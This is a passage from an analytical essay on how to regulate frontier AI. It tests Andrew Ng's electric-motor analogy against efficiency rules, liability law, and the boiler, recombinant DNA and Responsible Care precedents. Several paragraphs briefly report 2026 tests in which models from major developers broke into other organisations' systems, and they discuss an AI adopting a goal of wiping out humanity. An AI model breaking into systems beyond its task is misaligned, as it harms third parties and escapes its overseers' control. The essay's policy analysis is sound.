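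Finally, many makers stood to gain from the rule. They already sold better motors, or could do so cheaply, and wanted protection from competitors who didn't. OpenAI's request for mandatory national safety requirements may have a similar motive, which Ng would describe as pulling up the ladder. A minimum standard can protect both the public and established companies. With motors, anyone could measure whether the excluded products were worse. Showing that a small AI developer's model is less safe than a large one's is much harder, so Ng's suspicion is harder to dismiss.

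### What the efficiency rules do to Ng's argument

Ng says lawmakers shouldn't regulate motors, because nobody knows how a customer will use one. The Commission drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. It said in its impact assessment that an efficiency rule couldn't depend on what somebody bought the product for. It added that a motor is the one component in every motor-driven system, so one rule for motors would improve pumps, fans and conveyor belts together, probably with fewer regulations than covering each machine separately would take.

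The Commission could regulate both the technology and its applications. A pump with a motor inside must comply with both the motor rule and any EU efficiency rule for pumps. The AI Act has a similar structure, with duties for general-purpose models and separate rules for uses such as hiring.

Ng could still reasonably reply that a motor wastes electricity in every machine, whereas the danger of a bomb comes from its other parts. The efficiency rules show that governments can regulate a general-purpose component successfully, but only for a problem that the component causes wherever it is used. (The rules also don't apply to his favourite examples, because the EU exempts motors built specifically to drive electric vehicles, and most blenders use motors with brushes, which aren't covered.) The disagreement about AI is therefore largely about which dangers come from the model itself, wherever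 it is used.

### When the maker of a part is liable

Ng's imaginary law would make a motor company pay for every harmful use of its motors. Actual liability law is much narrower, but it doesn't let component makers off altogether. The usual American statement of the rule is in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which isn't a statute but has influenced many courts. The maker of a component is liable for harm caused by the finished product in two situations:

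- The component itself is defective, and the defect causes the harm.
- The maker takes a substantial part in fitting the component into the product's design, this makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

Suppose a blender injures someone. If the motor's insulation failed, the motor maker is liable. If the motor worked but the blender could start with its lid off, the blender company is liable, and the motor maker normally isn't unless its engineers helped design the blender without a safety switch. A motor maker that sold a sound motor to a stranger who built a bomb would not be liable, because the motor wasn't defective and the maker didn't help design the bomb.

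Courts sometimes expect component makers to warn people too. In 2019 the US Supreme Court considered claims over asbestos parts that the Navy had added to ships' equipment. The court held that, under maritime law, a manufacturer must warn of the danger from a part someone else adds if its product requires the part, it has reason to know the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to believe users will realise this.

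Ng was right that unlimited liability would be disastrous for motor makers. However, SB 1047 in its final form asked AI developers for reasonable care, which is much closer to ordinary law than to the rule in his example. (His letter criticised an earlier version.)

Deciding what counts as a defect in a model is harder. A model that answers a criminal's question may be doing what its developer intended, or it may have poor safeguards that a court would call defective. If a model breaks into a stranger's computer while carrying out an innocent task, the case for a defect is much stronger. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a "product". A new EU directive counts software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

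The leading AI developers make finished products as well as components. OpenAI sells other businesses access to its models, but it also runs ChatGPT, so it makes both the motor and the blender. The component rule gives a company no protection for the finished products it sells itself.

A reader commenting on a reply to Ng by Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported SB 1047, pointed out that gun makers have a similar defence: they can't control what customers do. But the gun industry didn't trust ordinary liability rules to protect it from lawsuits over crimes committed with its guns, so it lobbied for a special law. Congress passed that law in 2005, shielding gun makers from most such suits.

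### Where a model stops resembling a motor

AI developers find unplanned abilities in new models, which is one reason they test them. Building a bigger electric motor doesn't produce surprises of this kind, because its designers choose its power, speed and size and can predict fairly well what it will do in any machine. A model's developers choose its training data and compute, but they can't work out from these alone whether it will be able to break into a well-protected network.

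A model can also cause harm before anyone has built an application. Ng's Senate statement described AI technology as a system that may sit in a company's data centre, where staff can test it before any end user has access. He argued that regulation should start with the applications people then build from it. But in 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organisations' systems during tests, before there was an application to regulate. His proposal to scale duties by the number of users would not have covered these tests either, because they had no users in the ordinary sense.

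The horsepower comparison has another weakness. A motor in a bioweapons laboratory spins a centrifuge for someone who already knows what to do with it. A sufficiently capable model could supply some of the expertise a person lacks, so its abilities affect who can run the laboratory. Ng doubts that this help would be enough, since the laboratory work would remain very difficult. That claim depends on how capable models are, so it would need rechecking as they improve.

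The comparison fits most everyday harms much better. An AI system that rejects loan applicants because of their race does so at a particular bank with particular data, and a test of the underlying model won't reveal it. The same model could be harmless in a spelling checker. Sexual deepfakes and fake product reviews also depend on what people do with the technology, and Ng supports laws against both. For these harms, a law covering the use will reach more offenders than one covering only the largest models.

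### The replies to Ng

Some of Ng's critics deny that safety rules for frontier models are unusual. Bengio (2024) called SB 1047 a bare minimum for dealing with foreseeable risks. Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, pointed out that drug, aviation and car companies already have to evaluate their products against set standards. Both were answering the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, who had also opposed the bill. Ng could accept most of Marcus's examples, because drugs and cars are products with known uses. Aircraft engines fit his argument less well. Regulators certify them as components because an engine failure is dangerous in any aircraft.

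Constantin notes that the EU's AI Act names loss of control in the same paragraph as model misuse. But Ng disputes that loss of control is likely, and listing a risk doesn't show that it is.

Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, agrees with Ng that regulators pay too much attention to what a model can do. Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who has co-founded several technology companies, would focus on what AI systems do once people use them, with independent experts assessing their behaviour continuously. But his main reason is that AI systems are hard to predict, "much like with human actors", which makes them unlike motors. The comparison with people also allows for some checks in advance, since doctors and drivers have to qualify before they start. Stoica would keep testing before release as a baseline.

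Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made nearly the same distinction as Ng in September 2026. He told journalists at Dumfries House in Scotland that AI is a technology and that governments should regulate the products that use it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Regulate the products*). Nvidia sells chips to most of the big developers, so it has an interest in light rules for AI. But Huang also called for strict testing in sealed laboratories before release, as with a car or an aircraft engine. A law requiring such tests would have to apply to the model, because the developer has the laboratory.

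### Ng's best answer

Ng's best answer is probably that the same abilities do both good and harm, so limiting the model takes away both. A model that finds security flaws can help an attacker break in or help a software company fix the flaw first. He told the Senate that defenders have the advantage when flaws become easier to find. A government can also make harm more difficult without restricting models. For bioweapons, he suggested listing every step an attacker must complete and writing rules to block some of them. Such rules would also work against someone using a foreign or downloaded model, which a law on American developers might not.

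He adds that lawmakers should estimate a catastrophic risk before regulating it. His own example concerned human extinction over the next century. He put the chance that a leading AI system would adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity at less than 1 in 1,000, the chance that other AI systems would fail to raise the alarm or stop it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that it would gain the means at less than 1 in 100. Multiplied together, these give

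1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000.

Breaking the risk into steps helps show where people disagree, but the result depends almost entirely on the probability assigned to each step. If the first two chances were each 1 in 10, the result would be 1 in 10,000, a thousand times higher. The steps may also be connected, because whatever made one company's system go wrong could affect similar systems that were supposed to stop it. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and admitted that his assumptions were debatable. The calculation also covers only extinction, so it can't help a legislature decide whether to worry about an attack that shuts down a few hundred hospitals.

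Ng conceded that defenders might not always have the advantage in cyberattacks, since a hostile government with advanced AI could attack a regional bank that had nothing comparable. He proposed investing in AI-enabled defences and having the government spread good security practices, neither of which requires a law about models. Stronger defences might also have helped the organisations that AI models got into during the 2026 tests. But it seems unfair to leave the victims to pay for containing another company's experiment, and only a rule that applied to the developer during testing would change that.

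## Steam boilers, recombinant DNA and chemical plants

A law eventually replaced Europe's voluntary agreement on electric motors. Engineers, scientists and companies also wrote their own safety rules for steam boilers, recombinant DNA and chemical plants, with different results. American states turned the engineers' boiler rules into law. The biologists' rules for recombinant DNA became compulsory for laboratories with federal grants, but Congress never extended them to private companies. The chemical industry kept its Responsible Care programme voluntary, while Congress regulated chemical plants separately.

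### Boiler explosions and the Brockton disaster

A steam boiler heats water under pressure. If its metal shell gives way, much of the water turns to steam at once and the boiler bursts. Factories raised the typical pressure from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890 to get more work out of their engines, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the ten years after ASME was founded in 1880, or about four a week.

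Congress had regulated steamboat boilers since 1838, but the first law required inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe and didn't define "safe". Local judges chose the inspectors, so standards varied from place to place. A stricter law in 1852 required pressure tests and licensed engineers. Even so, in 1865 the *Sultana*, severely overcrowded and with a badly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,700 people. In 1871 Congress created a single federal inspection service.

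Factories had nothing similar. According to ASME's *Engineering History*, no state had a legal code for boilers before the explosion at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, on 10 March 1905. The factory was using an old backup boiler during maintenance on the newer one. The old boiler shot up through three floors and the roof, and the building collapsed on the workers. Burning coals started fires, and gas from broken pipes fed them. The disaster killed 58 people and injured 117.

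Massachusetts responded to the Brockton explosion by creating a five-member Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. The board consisted of the state's chief inspector and one representative each for boiler makers, boiler users, insurers and operating engineers. The Brockton explosion had killed dozens of people in one morning. Earlier explosions had killed many more in total, but ASME notes that their consequences were local and that most drew little national attention.

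### How the engineers' code became law

Insurers had been inspecting factory boilers for decades before Massachusetts made inspection compulsory. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent inspectors to the boilers it covered because an inspection cost much less than paying for an explosion. It could refuse to insure a dangerous boiler, but it couldn't stop the owner from running it uninsured. The Massachusetts requirement closed this gap, and because the state accepted inspections by approved insurers, it gained trained inspectors without having to hire them.

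Other states began to write their own rules, and manufacturers that sold boilers across the country worried that a boiler legal in one state might be illegal in the next. ASME appointed a committee in 1911 to write a uniform code and published the first edition in 1915. As a professional society, ASME couldn't force anyone to follow the code, but a state legislature could adopt it instead of writing its own technical rules. In 1919 the chief inspectors of several states and cities formed a National Board to make inspection more uniform too. Nearly every state has since adopted the code in some form.

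The code was easy to enforce because it turned "safe" into numbers. One of its main rules limits a boiler's working pressure to

*P* = (*S* × *t* × *E*) / (*R* × *F*).

Here *S* is the strength of the steel, *t* the thickness of the plate, *E* the strength of the riveted joint as a share of the solid plate's, *R* the boiler's inside radius and *F* a safety factor of 5. Suppose the steel can withstand 55,000 pounds per square inch, the plate is half an inch thick, the joint is 80% as strong as the plate and the radius is 36 inches. The limit is then

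(55,000 × 0.5 × 0.8) / (36 × 5) ≈ 122 pounds per square inch.

An inspector can measure the plate and read the pressure gauge. He can also fill the boiler with cold water and raise the pressure to 183 pounds, one and a half times the limit. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler usually leaks during this test instead of exploding.

Boiler explosions became rare in the United States over the following decades, but the code probably wasn't the only cause. Steelmaking improved, welding replaced rivets, and insurers had been screening out bad boilers long before 1915. Many factories also replaced their boilers with electric motors powered by central stations, so the count of explosions exaggerates the improvement in safety. If a country went from 200 explosions a year among 100,000 boilers to 50 among 50,000 (invented numbers), explosions would have fallen by three-quarters but the risk per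 boiler only by half, and better steel could account for that reduction in risk.

Wildeford gives the similar example of a dam collapse at Austin, Pennsylvania, which killed 78 people in 1911 and led directly to the state's first dam safety law. But he points out that a dam failure is local and often gives warning through signs of structural stress, whereas an advanced AI system might cause harm worldwide before anyone could respond.

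His argument applies more to the worst AI disasters than to smaller ones. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026, for example, gave legislators some warning. But insurers would find it harder to do for AI what they did for boilers. Hartford could learn which boilers were bad risks from hundreds of explosions a year. Insurers have no such record of AI catastrophes to set prices from, and AI has no equivalent of the pressure formula.

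### The scientists' moratorium

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. They can insert it into bacteria, which copy it and sometimes produce useful proteins such as human insulin. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial genes to a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters. A fellow biologist telephoned to object that the hybrid might end up in *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Berg postponed that part of the experiment.

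In July 1974 Berg and a group of colleagues asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in other cells. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines.

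About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. Fredrickson (1991), who became NIH's director a few months after the meeting, recounts it day by day in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. On the third evening, lawyers explained that scientists could be liable for accidents, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might get the final say over their experiments. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement themselves. The next day they voted to restart most of the work, with precautions matched to the suspected danger. Only four or five people voted against, including James Watson, who had helped to launch the moratorium.

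NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted its statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. The permanent guidelines, issued in mid-1976, were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of physical containment, from P1, which was like an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines listed the precautions needed for each kind of experiment and banned a few experiments.

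### How grants made the guidelines compulsory

Fredrickson emphasises in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the new rules were "guidelines, not regulations". Many of the instructions used "should", although NIH had changed some to "shall" after a public hearing. Fredrickson felt he couldn't delay the guidelines, because by 1976 the voluntary agreements from Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists".

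NIH had no statute to enforce its guidelines, so it made compliance a condition of its grants, and other federal agencies did the same. The ethicist LeRoy Walters explains in a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that this worked because the federal government paid for most recombinant DNA research in the 1970s. A scientist who ignored the guidelines could lose the money their laboratory depended on.

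NIH carried out the threat at least once. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without authorisation to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. An NIH committee found that he had violated the guidelines and the rules on human experiments. Although he had treated the patients abroad, NIH penalised his existing grants and limited his ability to win new ones for three years.

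### Why private companies stayed outside

A company that paid for its own research had no grant to lose. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a new law could extend the guidelines to everyone. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977 alone by Talbot's count, or 12 over the two-year Congress by Fredrickson's. None reached the floor of either chamber.

One dispute was over whether a federal law should override stricter local rules, the same question that now divides Congress over AI. In February 1977 NIH invited leading scientists to read parts of the proposed legislation, including the heavy penalties, and many were soon lobbying against it. Legislators lost enthusiasm over the next two years as scientists made their case.

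Some local governments acted on their own. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier research at Harvard and MIT in 1976 while a panel of residents studied it. The panel included a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business, and none of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the work continue under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the city council agreed. Several other towns, along with New York State and Maryland, also made the guidelines mandatory. This was much easier because a detailed standard already existed, as it had with boilers.

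*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that most companies complied with the guidelines even where no law required it. NIH set up a formal voluntary scheme in 1980, and 51 companies had registered their safety committees with it by 1983. Some also asked NIH to approve large-scale production of insulin and growth hormone. Companies had reason to cooperate because the health secretary had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other regulators to use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to industry, and a company that wanted to sell a new drug would eventually need the FDA's approval. But NIH could offer only limited protection for trade secrets, which gave companies a reason to tell it less.

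### How the rules became looser

Within six months of publishing the guidelines, NIH knew they needed revision. Experts at a 1977 workshop agreed that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA couldn't turn it into a dangerous germ. But the guidelines contained no procedure for changing them, and the first revision took until the end of 1978. After that the rules loosened quickly, as Johnson and Talbot describe.

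| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| December 1978 | Less containment for most experiments, exemptions for the safest ones, and a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Less containment for many experiments with K-12, which about 80% of studies used |
| November 1980 | Less containment for more experiments, and simpler notification |
| July 1981 | An exemption for most work with K-12 and a few similar organisms |
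| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding |

In 1981 David Baltimore, who had helped to organise the Asilomar conference, and another scientist proposed turning all of the NIH guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. After considering the idea for months, the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions that received NIH money. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines together delayed recombinant DNA research by two or three years at most, which seems acceptable given how little anyone knew about the danger in 1975.

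The funding route would not work for frontier AI, because private investors and customers pay for most of it. This route has weakened even in medicine. Federal spending on health research rose from $6.8 billion in 1986 to $13.4 billion in 1995, but industry's spending rose from $6.2 billion to $18.6 billion, so the federal share of their combined spending fell from 52% to 42%. It would also be hard to loosen AI rules the way the recombinant DNA rules were loosened. Biologists could study one strain of bacteria for years and then exempt most of the work that used it, but AI developers replace their models every few months, so evidence that one model is safe may not apply to the next.

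### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company suffered for its rivals' failures. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

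The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, launched Responsible Care in October 1989. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes listed what companies had to manage but set no targets for results. They required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how large it should be, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper.

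Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time researchers studied the programme. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The approach was lenient partly because antitrust law restricts how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

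This let companies exploit the programme in two ways. A company with a poor record could join to look respectable, or a member could sign the codes and do very little. Either would benefit from a better public image that other companies had paid for. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified such collective action problems in an Australian study of Responsible Care. Nash points out that companies that never joined could also benefit, because the association lobbied for the whole industry.

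### How King and Lenox tested the programme

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. It used the reports that American factories must file each year on their releases of toxic chemicals. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, starting before the programme did. The programme had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants.

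A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each release by toxicity. They divided its weight by the smallest accidental spill that a company had to report to the government. That limit was one pound for a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released ten pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would therefore score

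10/1 + 5,000/5,000 = 11.

They then compared each plant's score with the score expected for its size and type of production, so that a large plant wouldn't look worse than a small one just because it made more chemicals. A company's score was the average for its plants, with more weight on the larger ones.

Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme began, and in the main analysis they also improved more slowly. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years. But non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members improved no faster than they had before.

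In King and Lenox's more cautious analysis, which controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That analysis relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study therefore provides no evidence that Responsible Care reduced members' emissions, but it doesn't firmly establish that the programme slowed their reductions. It also covers only routine pollution, so members might have improved more in other areas, such as preventing accidents.

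King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with a programme in the American nuclear industry, where plant operators inspect one another through an industry institute backed by a government regulator. The institute had twice passed its findings about a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know what a company is doing and have no stake in protecting it.

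### Outside certification and binding law

The industry did add outside checks. In its reply to the study, reported in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it said that by October 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme "with third-party verification". It later made outside certification of the management system a condition of membership. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report said his research with Lenox had played a direct role in improving the programme.

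Certification made it harder for companies to sign the codes and do nothing, because auditors could ask for records and interview employees. But auditors check whether a company has a working system for managing pollution, and the company still sets most of its own targets, so a plant with high emissions could pass. The credit given in the federal report is so far evidence that research changed the programme's design, not that certification reduced pollution.

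Congress had meanwhile passed laws that applied to both members and non-members. In 1986, two years after Bhopal, it required factories to publish their toxic releases, which gave King and Lenox their data. In 1990 it ordered limits on emissions of hazardous air pollutants and new rules to prevent chemical accidents. In 1992 the workplace safety regulator required plants with dangerous chemicals to analyse their hazards and investigate serious incidents. These requirements may explain part of the industry's overall improvement, though Lenox mainly credited public pressure and more efficient production.

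Bhopal led to both a voluntary programme, Responsible Care, and binding laws. Responsible Care didn't prevent the laws of 1990, though it may have influenced their content. Unlike the boiler code, it never became the basis for regulation, partly because it set no limits that an inspector could enforce.

King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. They could compare thousands of plants because the law required every large plant to report the same chemicals in pounds. At most a few dozen companies develop frontier models, and there is no common unit for measuring how dangerous those models are.
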